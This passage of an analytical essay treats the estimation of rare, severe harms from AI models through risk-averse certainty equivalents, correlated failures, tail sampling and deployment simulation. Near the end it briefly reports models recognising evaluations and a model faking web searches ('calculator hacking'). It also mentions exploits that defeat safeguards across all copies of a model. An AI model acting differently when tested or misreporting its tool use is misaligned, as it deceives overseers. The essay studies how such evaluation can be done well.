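An evaluator who chooses the 2% version of model A for one run and model B for a million may seem inconsistent. The economist Paul Samuelson accused a colleague of the same inconsistency in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson had offered him a coin toss in which he would either win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused a single toss but said he would take a hundred, because the law of averages would make him virtually sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, since a hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a one in 2,300 chance of an overall loss (Stefánsson, *Is risk aversion irrational?*).

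Samuelson's objection works backwards from the last toss. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth the earlier tosses could leave him with, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. After 99 tosses he would then refuse the hundredth, whatever had happened so far. That makes the 99th toss effectively the last, so he would refuse it too, and the same reasoning applies to every toss back to the first. Samuelson concluded that someone who maximises expected utility and refuses the single bet throughout that range must also refuse any number of independent repetitions.

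Samuelson also thought that people misunderstand why insurance works. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. Risk falls for each owner when more owners share the same ships, so he suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Similarly, the total harm from a million runs of model B is far more uncertain than the harm from one run, and only the average harm per run becomes predictable. A fund that shared the losses among all users would reduce each user's risk, but running more copies of the model would not.

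Whether the argument applies to an evaluator of harm depends on the assumption about wealth. Suppose a deployment has already caused harm of *c*. One more run of the 2% version of A adds 0.04*c* + 0.02 to expected squared harm, and one more run of B adds 0.02*c* + 1. B becomes the better choice once *c* passes 49, which would normally happen early in a deployment of a million runs. An evaluator who squares harm can therefore consistently choose A for one run and B for a million. Samuelson allowed for this in a footnote warning that a long sequence might be acceptable if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes.

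An exponential evaluator can't avoid this in the same way, because *c* doesn't affect its ranking. With *θ* at 0.1, it prefers the 2% version of A even for a million runs, and so accepts harm of about 20,000 instead of about 10,000, although the chance of B turning out worse is less than one in a trillion.

Later economists disagreed about how common the exception is. Ross's *Adding Risks* (1999) argued that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". According to Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the main condition for this result is that the penalty for losses grows more slowly than any exponential. Power disutility meets this condition. Zhao regards exponential utility as extraordinarily risk-averse, and gives an example in which someone would rather lose $50 for certain than face a one-in-10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

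Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reaches the opposite result for people who become more cautious as they become poorer, as economists usually assume people do. In one of his calculations, a person needs at least $401 in wealth to accept one of Samuelson's bets and at least $1,103 to accept eleven, because more bets could bring their wealth close to zero, where their utility falls without limit.

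Whelan's result shows that an evaluator who uses squared harm cares less about the spread of further harm the more harm has already occurred. That seems wrong for a health service with a fixed number of beds, where each additional patient matters more as the beds fill up. If harm could exhaust a fixed capacity like this, a larger deployment may call for more caution about the spread of harm.

Other critics rejected expected utility itself. According to Stefánsson, the psychologist Lola Lopes counted Samuelson's result among the strongest arguments against the theory, and the economist Matthew Rabin called its conclusion "crazy". In *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, Chew and Epstein (1987) showed that more general theories let a person refuse one bet at every level of wealth and still accept many of them.

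Stefánsson traces the dispute to a principle called Event-Wise Dominance, which implies here that someone who would decline the hundredth toss after every possible result of the first 99 should prefer 99 tosses to a hundred. But a hundred tosses turn out better than 99 whenever the hundredth is won, so the principle is less undeniable than it sounds. Stefánsson argues that anyone who thinks expected utility is too strict about risk already has reason to reject the principle, and with it Samuelson's argument. Evaluators who use a certainty equivalent accept the principle because they maximise expected utility, but those who use tail averages or Buchak's theory can reject it.

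A drawback of rejecting it is that the verdict may then depend on whether the evaluator considers a decision alone or as part of a series. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that people who judge long courses of action by Buchak's theory will make nearly the same choices as expected-utility maximisers. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments do not defeat theories that allow for risk aversion.

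Zhao defends using the mean in moral decisions by appealing to the long run. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease, and a health official can either save 400 of them for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all 1,000. Many people would take the safe option if they faced the choice only once. But if agencies around the world face hundreds of similar, independent decisions, always taking the risky option will almost certainly save more lives. Zhao argues that each official should therefore follow the policy that is best for the whole series.

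By that reasoning, an evaluator who compares models many times a year should choose the model with the lowest mean harm each time. The argument holds only if no single decision outweighs all the others, which is doubtful if one model could cause a catastrophe. The outcomes must also be independent. Zhao points out that if one toss settled all hundred bets, the colleague would win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept that.

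### When failures share a cause

Copies of one AI model may tend to fail together, much more like a hundred bets on one coin toss than bets on a hundred separate tosses. They share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make others fail too. A single trigger, such as an update to a popular software package or a web page that many agents read, could reach thousands of copies within hours. Someone who finds an exploit, such as a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, can use it against every copy or publish it for others to use.

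In the extreme case, all million runs of model B fail together with probability 0.0001, and otherwise none fails. The mean total is still 0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000. But with *γ* at 2, the CE is √(0.0001 × 100,000,000²) = 1,000,000, about a hundred times as high as when failures are independent.

A model from insurance covers the cases in between. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the total loss from advanced AI as a sum over incidents, with one distribution for the number of incidents and another for their size. In the simplest version, the sizes are independent of each other and of the number, and the variance of the total is the expected number of incidents times the expected squared size. The table applies this to model B, with failures grouped into incidents of different sizes.

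| Failures per incident | Expected incidents in a million runs | CE of total harm, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,050 |
| 100 | 1 | 14,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |

Mean total harm is 10,000 in every row, and any given run fails with probability 0.0001. Even if only 1% of B's failures come from a cause that makes every copy fail at once, and the other 99% are independent, the CE is again about 100,500. If all of model A's failures shared one cause, its CE would be 100,000, ten times that of model B with independent failures. Whether failures share a cause can therefore matter more than the choice between the two models.

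Multiplying the certainty equivalent (CE) of one run by the number of runs gives the correct CE for the whole deployment with a power curve only if all the runs fail together, and with an exponential curve if they fail independently.

Testers can't distinguish the rows of the table by testing runs separately. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes model B fail, and they try a million different prompts. They will see about 100 failures whether such a prompt reaches one user at a time after release or every user on the same morning. If the trigger is an exploit that nobody has found yet, they will see no failures, however many runs they add.

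Testers can learn more by repeating one condition many times, for example by giving 1,000 copies the same malicious web page and counting how many fail. This measures how far a failure would spread once the trigger appeared, but not how likely the trigger is to appear. To estimate that kind of probability, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of events that have never happened and that insurance underwriters independently estimate each event's likelihood and cost.

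Separating the copies can reduce the shared risk without making any copy safer. Rheinberger and Treich use the example of the US President and Vice President, who do not travel together. If each flight crashes with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is 2*p* whether they share a plane or not. The probability that both die is *p* if they share a plane and *p*² if they fly separately. If *p* is one in 10,000, *p*² is one in 100 million. Two hospitals that use unrelated models gain similar protection if the models don't have the same flaw.

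### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on why a larger harm should count for more than its size.

If the reason is what a large loss does to one person, the curve belongs on that person's harm. A loss of £100,000 may ruin someone, while a hundred people might each manage a loss of £1,000. Good results for other users do nothing for the person who is ruined, so this harm doesn't average out over a million users. A single run is the right unit if each victim suffers from only one run. If the same person relies on a model every day, the evaluator should first add up that person's losses across runs. (The evaluator also has to measure harm in money here. If *h* already reflects how badly the person's life goes, the curve counts the ruin twice.)

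An incident is the better unit when harms make each other worse. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients elsewhere, but not if the same attack has disabled every hospital nearby. The evaluator should add up the harm from all the runs that contributed to the attack, apply the curve to that sum, and then add the expected disutilities of separate incidents. Because this method applies the curve to each incident separately, if every failure is its own incident, model B's expected squared harm stays at a hundred times model A's, however many runs there are.

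It is hard to decide where an incident ends. Rheinberger and Treich note that deaths can be grouped by cause, population, time or place. Dividing one incident of harm 1,000 into ten incidents of harm 100 reduces the total squared harm from 1,000,000 to 100,000, so developers have an incentive to divide incidents. Evaluators can limit this by setting the boundary before the test and basing it on what makes the harms combine, such as hospitals' reliance on each other for spare beds.

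The whole deployment is the right unit for anyone who must bear the total, such as a government that has promised to compensate victims. If failures are independent, that government can nearly rely on the mean, and most of its attention should go to shared causes. (Whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out is a separate, moral question.)

Even a deployment has no natural boundary, because the same government also bears losses from floods and epidemics. Under a power curve, those other losses change the result. Suppose they are certain to total 1,000,000, and all of model B's runs fail together or not at all. With *γ* at 2, adding model B raises the CE of the government's total losses by about 421,000, less than half of B's CE of 1,000,000 on its own. Under an exponential curve, B would add the same amount with or without the other losses.

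## How well can the number be estimated when failures are rare?

The certainty equivalents calculated so far for models A and B assume that the failure rates are known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate those rates from a test, and a test of ordinary size may contain one severe failure or none.

### One failure more or less

Model B fails once in 10,000 runs on average, but a test of 10,000 runs could contain no failures, one or several. The table shows how likely each result is and the plug-in estimate for each, which an evaluator gets by putting the observed harms straight into the formulas.

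| Failures of model B in 10,000 runs | Chance | Estimated mean harm | Estimated CE, *γ* = 2 | Estimated CE, *θ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.01 | 1 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.02 | 1.41 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.03 | 1.73 | 20.3 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 0.04 or more | 2 or more | 22.8 or more |

In 37% of these tests, model B would look harmless. The same number of runs is enough for model A, which would fail about 100 times and usually get an estimated CE between 0.09 and 0.11. So more than a third of evaluators would rank B as the better model, even though its true CE is ten times A's when *γ* is 2.

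A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on a model's plausible failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An evaluator can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

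After 10,000 runs with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If a failure would cause harm of 100, the CE with *γ* at 2 could be as high as 100 × √0.0003 = 1.73. The evaluator has to assume the harm of 100, because a test with no failures provides no evidence about how bad a failure would be. The limits below show how much the result depends on that assumption.

| Clean runs | Harm 100, *γ* = 2 | Harm 1,000, *γ* = 2 | Harm 100, *θ* = 0.1 | Harm 1,000, *θ* = 0.1 |
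|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 919 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 873 |

With squared harm, halving the limit takes four times as many clean runs. An evaluator would need 3 million clean runs to show that a model whose failures could cause a harm of 100 has a CE no higher than model A's 0.1. Under exponential disutility with a possible harm of 1,000, multiplying the number of clean runs by 100 lowers the limit only from 919 to 873. The rule also assumes that test runs resemble later use, so it puts no limit on failures whose shared trigger was absent from the test.

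Some evaluators prefer a single estimate to a limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures in *N* trials. This method, called Jeffreys smoothing, keeps the estimated rate above zero even when no failures are seen. After 10,000 clean runs of model B, it gives a rate of about 0.00005, half the true rate, and a CE of 0.71 if the evaluator assumes harm of 100. The added ½ is a statistical convention, though, and a model that could never fail would get the same estimates after as many runs.

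Resampling the observed runs, a common way to put error bars on a test result, is misleading when the test found no failures. Every resample will also contain no failures, so the error bars will have zero width.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimates of mean harm and of the mean of *h*² are both right on average over many tests, because the tests that miss model B's failures balance the tests that happen to catch several. But the evaluator then takes the square root of the mean of *h*² to get the CE, and the square root is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the estimated CE is too low on average. With 10,000 runs per test, model B's estimated CE averages 0.77 instead of 1. It averages 0.31 with 1,000 runs and 0.99 with 100,000. The logarithm in the exponential CE also lowers the average estimate, to about 9.1 instead of 11.6 with 10,000 runs per test.

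The bias gets worse when a developer chooses among models by their scores. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each as dangerous as model B, tests each one 10,000 times and releases the version with the lowest estimated CE. There is a 99% chance that at least one version shows no failures, so the released version will almost always appear to have a CE of zero. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove this selection effect, but 37% of fresh tests would also show no failures.

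Errors in grading can matter as much as errors in counting. If model B fails once in 10,000 runs and a judge grades the failure as 10 instead of 100, the estimated CE falls from 1 to 0.1 with *γ* at 2, and from 11.64 to 0.0017 with *θ* at 0.1. Grading too high can distort the estimate just as much. If a judge grades one of model A's hundred mild failures as 100, A's estimated CE with *γ* at 2 rises from 0.1 to 1.005, slightly above B's correct estimate of 1. Since even good judges disagree about severe cases, it makes sense for several people to examine every failure near the top of the scale.

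If every failure causes the same harm *h* and failures occur at rate *p*, the power CE is *h* × *p*^(1/*γ*). When *γ* is above 1, an error in the rate therefore affects the CE less than a proportionally equal error in the harm. With *γ* at 2, underestimating the rate by a factor of four underestimates the CE by a factor of two, while underestimating the harm by a factor of four underestimates the CE by a factor of four.

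### When there is no typical size of failure

Every failure of model B causes harm of 100, but real harms vary, and in some fields the largest are many times the typical harm. A standard way to describe such harms is a power-law tail, in which the probability that harm exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*) for large *x*. The tail index *a* determines how quickly this probability falls as *x* grows. If *a* is 1.5, harms above 1,000 are 10^1.5, or about 32, times as likely as harms above 10,000.

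The power CE is finite only if harms become rarer faster than their disutility grows. A harm ten times as large is 10^*a* times rarer and 10^*γ* times as bad, so each tenfold range of harm contributes 10^(*γ* − *a*) times as much to the expected disutility as the range below it. The sum of these contributions is finite if *γ* is less than *a* and infinite otherwise. If *a* is 1.5, an evaluator can use a *γ* of 1.24 but not 2. The exponential CE is infinite for any *θ* above zero, because exp(*θx*) eventually outgrows every power of *x*.

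Every test gives a finite estimate, because the observed harms are finite, so the evaluator may not notice that the true CE is infinite. The estimate keeps rising as the test gets larger. With *a* at 1.5 and *γ* at 2, observing a thousand times as many failures makes the typical estimate about three times as high. If *γ* is below *a* but at least half of it, the usual error bars are meaningless because the average of *h*^*γ* has infinite variance, although the true CE is finite.

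Evaluators would have to estimate *a* from the largest harms they observe, which are also the rarest. Five severe failures are too few to distinguish an *a* of 1.5 from an *a* of 2.5, yet when *γ* is 2, the CE is infinite at 1.5 and finite at 2.5.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that heavy tails can arise from ignorance alone. He was writing about climate change, and called his result the dismal theorem. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the argument. It asks how much consumption people would give up today to have one more sure unit of consumption in the future, when future consumption *C* is uncertain. For people with constant relative risk aversion *η* (eta), the answer is

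*β* E[exp(−*ηY*)], where *Y* = ln *C*

and *β* is a discount factor for time. Apart from *β*, this is the average inside the exponential CE, with −*Y* as the harm and *η* as the curvature *θ*. A power-law tail on the bad side of *Y* therefore makes it infinite.

Weitzman derived such a tail from uncertainty about how large shocks can be. In his model, *Y* equals *μ* + *sZ*, where *μ* is known, *Z* is a random shock, and the scale *s* of the shocks must be learned from *n* past observations. Those observations can't completely rule out that *s* is much larger than they suggest, and averaging over that possibility gives *Y* a power-law tail of order *n* + *k*, where *k* depends on prior beliefs. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough for the exponential average to be finite.

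An evaluator who has to estimate the spread of harms from a limited test faces much the same problem. The problem is less severe with power disutility, because under Weitzman's assumptions only a few observations are needed for a finite average when the exponent is 2. This is somewhat reassuring if the observations come from the same process as the future catastrophe, but for a new kind of AI failure they may not.

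Economists mainly objected to the assumption about utility. William Nordhaus pointed out that the infinite result requires both a heavy tail and a utility function under which extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued that the value of extra consumption must have an upper limit, and that a heavy tail then need not justify more spending than a thin one. A simpler objection is that the infinite value applies only to the first tiny amount of guaranteed future consumption. Once people have secured that amount, consumption can no longer fall to zero, and the value of the next unit is finite. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that society should give up everything to prevent a catastrophe.

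Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a lower limit on consumption, which he linked to the value of a statistical life (an amount inferred from what people pay to reduce small risks of death). The answer is then finite but depends on the limit.

Capping the harm scale does the same for an evaluator. Suppose a model fails in 1% of runs, each failure causes harm of at least 1, and the probability that the harm from a failure exceeds *x* is *x*^(−1.5). The evaluator counts any harm above the cap as equal to the cap.

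| Cap on harm | Mean harm | CE, *γ* = 1.24 | CE, *γ* = 2 | CE, *θ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.089 | 1.1 | 850 |
| 1 million | 0.030 | 0.098 | 6.3 | 999,747 |
| 1 billion | 0.030 | 0.100 | 36 | almost 1 billion |

The cap hardly affects the first two measures. With *γ* at 2, it changes the CE by a factor of more than 30, and it almost entirely determines the exponential CE. A severity scale whose top level is "catastrophic" has a built-in cap, even if its designers never chose one, because it gives the worst imaginable outcome the same score as the mildest catastrophe. Some caps have a rationale. For example, if harm is measured in deaths, it can't exceed the number of people alive. But if the result depends on the cap, the evaluator should publish results for several caps.

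### Getting more from each run

Direct sampling takes many runs when failures are rare. An evaluator needs roughly 100 failures to estimate a failure rate to within about 10%, which means a million runs for model B. Several recent methods try to reduce the number of runs needed.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which here means sampling from a less safe variant of the model and reweighting the answers to correct for the difference. In tests of five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

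In direct sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For another model, Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request was five in a trillion, but the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. An accurate estimate for a single prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the same question in slightly different words.

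Estimates as low as five in a trillion are unchecked, because 10,000 direct samples can't confirm anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Even a direct estimate of one in 1,000 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it estimates the probability of an answer that a judge model classes as harmful, whatever its severity. In principle the method extends easily to a certainty equivalent, because the evaluator can reweight *D*(*h*) instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The best variant to sample from would then favour the most severe answers, and nobody in this study tried to build one.

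The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal workings, without needing any examples of failure. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be 0.01^20, or 10^(−40). This estimate assumes the features are independent, and a common cause that activated several together could make the true probability many orders of magnitude higher. The center reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

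A developer who expects a million queries needs to know about the worst query in a million, but can usually test only thousands, so another option is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, score each test query by how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it, and extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that this relationship is roughly linear under fairly general conditions.

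The ten highest scores cover only a tenfold range of rarity, however many queries are tested. With 1,000 test queries, they run from one in 100 to one in 1,000, so the line has to extend another thousandfold to reach one in a million. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Measuring the probability of harm directly takes a lot of compute, so they used the probability of one fixed, handwritten answer as a stand-in, which Angell and colleagues consider a weakness. Angell and colleagues instead used their own estimates of the probability of harm and predicted the worst cases among unseen queries well. However, they split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random between the test set and the unseen set, so the unseen queries were not very new.

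Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated tail probabilities without access to the models' weights. They studied extremely long answers and endless repetition, which are costly but mild failures. They needed between 200 and 3,700 evaluations per case, for probabilities down to about two in 10,000. In the four cases they also sampled directly, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct estimate. They claim accuracy only for the range those cases cover.

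Their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are close to what a certainty equivalent requires, since they give probabilities at several levels of severity.

| Length of answer (tokens) | Share of prompts that reach it |
|---|---|
| 878 | 10% |
| 1,719 | 1% |
| 8,118 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.03% |

Extrapolating from less extreme outcomes can also underestimate the tail. In these figures, the length roughly doubles between the 10% and 1% levels. Extending that trend as a power law would predict about 3,400 tokens at the 0.1% level, which is less than half the estimated figure. Similarly, in the factual-error benchmark described earlier, slopes fitted to mild errors usually predicted too few severe ones.

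The probabilities depend heavily on which prompts count as typical. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote an over-long answer to 55% of prompts from one artificial distribution and 0.9% of those from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their numbers as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

### Sampling aimed at the tail average

Many AI tasks consist of several steps, only some of which can lead to a severe failure. If an evaluator can restart a task from any intermediate step, running the whole task every time may be wasteful. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a small pilot test to estimate how much each step contributes to uncertainty about the tail average, then allocates the remaining samples accordingly. If ten steps occur equally often but only one can produce a bad result, the ideal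 allocation has a tenth of the squared error of sampling all ten equally.

In a simulated task where an agent has to walk along a cliff edge, the method's squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same amount of simulation, and 41% lower than when samples were allocated by how often the agent reached each position. The simple version was less reliable on recorded language-model workflows. With six model calls per question, it did worse than equal sampling for two of the six models tested, by 38% and 77%. The pilot had missed rare outcomes, so the method took too few samples from the steps that produced them. A safer version, which bases half of the allocation on how often runs visit each step, cut the squared error to 6–9% of equal sampling's.

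The method has no advantage when failures are rarer than the worst fraction being averaged, which is the case that matters most here. Bourigault and colleagues prove that the best allocation for the tail average is then the same as the best allocation for the mean. In their tests on financial questions, a comparable method aimed at the mean did clearly better in 15 of 16 settings.

An evaluator who wants a certainty equivalent could apply the same principle to *D*(*h*) by running the most tests where disutility varies most. The pilot would still be the weak point, because if no severe failure occurred in it, its results would give the evaluator no reason to look for one.

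### Do the tests resemble use?

Even a precise estimate is of little help if the test runs differ too much from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to make tests more realistic. The method, Deployment Simulation, takes recent conversations between users and an older model and replaces the older model's last reply with one from the new model. A grader model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

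Williams and colleagues evaluated the simulation method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared it with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. The standard tests covered nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so there were 27 cases to compare, one for each of the nine kinds at each of three changes of model. In 13 of these cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the standard tests did so in seven (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 cases, with 20 correct predictions from the simulation and 16 from the standard tests.

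Three of the standard tests' six misses involved extremist content. In those three, the tests found no failures in any of the models, so they couldn't predict any change, although the real failure rate rose almost eighteenfold in one case.

The simulation was less impressive at predicting the size of the rates. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, but for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error for that model was a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and pretends to have searched, and the real figure was 35.2. If failures have one size and *γ* is 2, a rate 21 times too low makes the CE 4.6 times too low. Differences between the simulated and the real software environment caused most of the largest errors, and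 Williams and colleagues expect to reduce them. (The final GPT-5.4 forecasts also date from after its release, though the team had not yet looked at the results.)

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of standard test runs, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones. This is a good reason to trust simulated conversations more than artificial ones, even where the simulations give rough forecasts. Outsiders can copy the approach with public chat records, but the forecasts are less accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 using a public dataset, against 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent conversations.

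When failures are very rare, making simulated conversations more realistic does not make up for having too few of them. OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, yet it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as three in a million. If the failure were a catastrophe with a harm of one million, the CE with *γ* at 2 could then be as high as 1,732 per conversation.

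Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues planned their search for new misbehaviour on the assumption that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could be confident only of finding types that occur at least once in 35,000 conversations. Old conversations also can't contain requests that users would make only to a more capable model.

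The rate of a rarer failure can be estimated by multiplying two rates: how often a dangerous situation arises, and how often the model fails in it. Suppose a model fails in 10% of stress-test runs that put it in the situation, and a search of old conversations finds that the situation arises in one conversation in a million. The model then fails this way in about one in ten million conversations, a rate that neither the stress test nor the search could have measured alone. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for future work, in which testers deliberately oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. The method works only for situations that testers have thought to look for.

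### Harms that no test has shown

For some harms, evaluators have no failures to count, so they have to describe how the harm could happen and judge its probability and size, as in the underwriting exercise that Carpenter and colleagues propose. These estimates can enter the same calculation as the test results, because expected disutility is a sum to which each scenario adds its probability multiplied by *D* of its harm.

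Suppose an evaluator has measured model A accurately and then adds a scenario with harm of 10,000.

| Chance of the scenario per run | Model A's mean harm | Model A's CE, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0100001 | 0.105 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.010001 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01001 | 0.33 |

The mean barely changes, while the CE could more than triple because of an event nobody has observed. Testing can't show which row is right, because ruling out even the highest of these probabilities would take 3 billion clean runs. With *θ* at 0.1, the exponential CE is between 9,700 and 9,800 in all three scenario rows, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed harm.

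Experts will often disagree by factors as large as these. If one says 1 in a billion, another says 1 in 100 billion and the evaluator trusts them equally, the evaluator should use the ordinary average, about 1 in 2 billion, because expected disutility is proportional to probability. This gives a CE of 0.25, whereas the geometric mean, 1 in 10 billion, would give 0.14. The average depends mostly on the more pessimistic expert's estimate, so it is worth asking that expert for detailed reasons.

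Breaking a scenario into steps makes those reasons easier to examine. For a large cyberattack, the steps might be that someone finds an exploit, it works on most copies of the model, and defenders respond too late. Testers can measure the second step, and records of past attacks give some evidence about the third. The probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, because an attacker who can find the exploit is probably also better than average at evading defenders. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would make the scenario look too unlikely.

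Evaluators should also publish the part of the estimate that comes from tests separately from the part that comes from judgement. In the 1-in-10-billion row, model A's expected squared harm is 0.02, half from failures in tests and half from the scenario. A reader who finds the scenario far-fetched can subtract its half and take the square root of the rest, but can't do this if the evaluator reports only the final 0.14.

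## Do people and regulators weigh one disaster more than many small accidents?

An evaluator who has estimated a harm distribution still needs a value for *γ*, and might try to infer it from the choices of the public and its safety regulators. If they treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total harm, their choices should show how much worse. Most surveys suggest that the public does not see the large accident as worse, although officials have long assumed that it does. In 1975, as Rheinberger and Treich recount, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept much more total damage from frequent small accidents than from rare severe ones.

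### Surveys about accidental deaths

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives, usually as if they were in charge of public safety. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance (a preference for the option whose possible death tolls vary more), three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

In a 1984 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, although the other option would have saved more lives on average. These students therefore gave large accidents less than proportional weight.

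In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes put a simpler question to 222 people, asking whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, but this figure may be too high. Respondents answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and someone who considers the two cases equally bad should also disagree that one is worse. A follow-up question avoided this problem by making respondents spend a safety budget on either large or small accidents, and 23% chose the large ones.

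In a 2012 Swedish survey on traffic safety, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents, while public administrators had no clear preference. About 40% of the administrators favoured preventing large accidents, 40% favoured preventing small ones and 20% were indifferent.

### An exponent of 0.84

These answers show which option people prefer, but not how strongly. To estimate the strength of preference, Rheinberger asked people in 2010 to choose between road-safety scenarios that differed in the numbers of accidents and deaths, with between one and six deaths a year. He fitted a power function for disutility to their choices and obtained an exponent of 0.84, which makes disutility concave.

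With that exponent, an accident that kills six people is about 4.5 times as bad as one that kills one person. If the same exponent held for much larger accidents, one that killed 100 would be about 48 times as bad. Model A would then have a CE of 0.0042 and model B a CE of 0.0017, so A would look 2.4 times as bad as B. With the earlier evaluator's exponent of 1.24, B looked about 2.4 times as bad as A.

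Rheinberger also estimated exponents for individual people, as Abrahamsson and Johansson had done in 2006. In both studies, people stated the number of deaths that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researchers used each answer to set the next question. This produces a series of death tolls that the person judges to worsen by equal amounts. If someone's series ran 10, 25, 45, the gaps would be growing, so each further death would count for less and the exponent would be below 1. Most people in both studies had exponents below 1.

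### Results that point the other way

The three studies that found catastrophe aversion are very different from one another.

In 1982, Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people to choose between sacrificing one anonymous person to save 99 others and letting all 100 face an independent 1% chance of death. Both options kill one person on average, but the gamble has a 26% chance of killing two or more. Of the 118 people asked, 100 approved of the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of their 53 subjects preferred the gamble. Neither result is much evidence of how people weigh disasters, because the gamble has less than a 1% chance of killing more than four people.

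Hubert and colleagues interviewed 22 senior French public administrators in 1991. They asked what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with ten deaths. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000. Lower answers express catastrophe aversion, and the administrators were strongly averse. Rheinberger and Treich urge caution about this result because the officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

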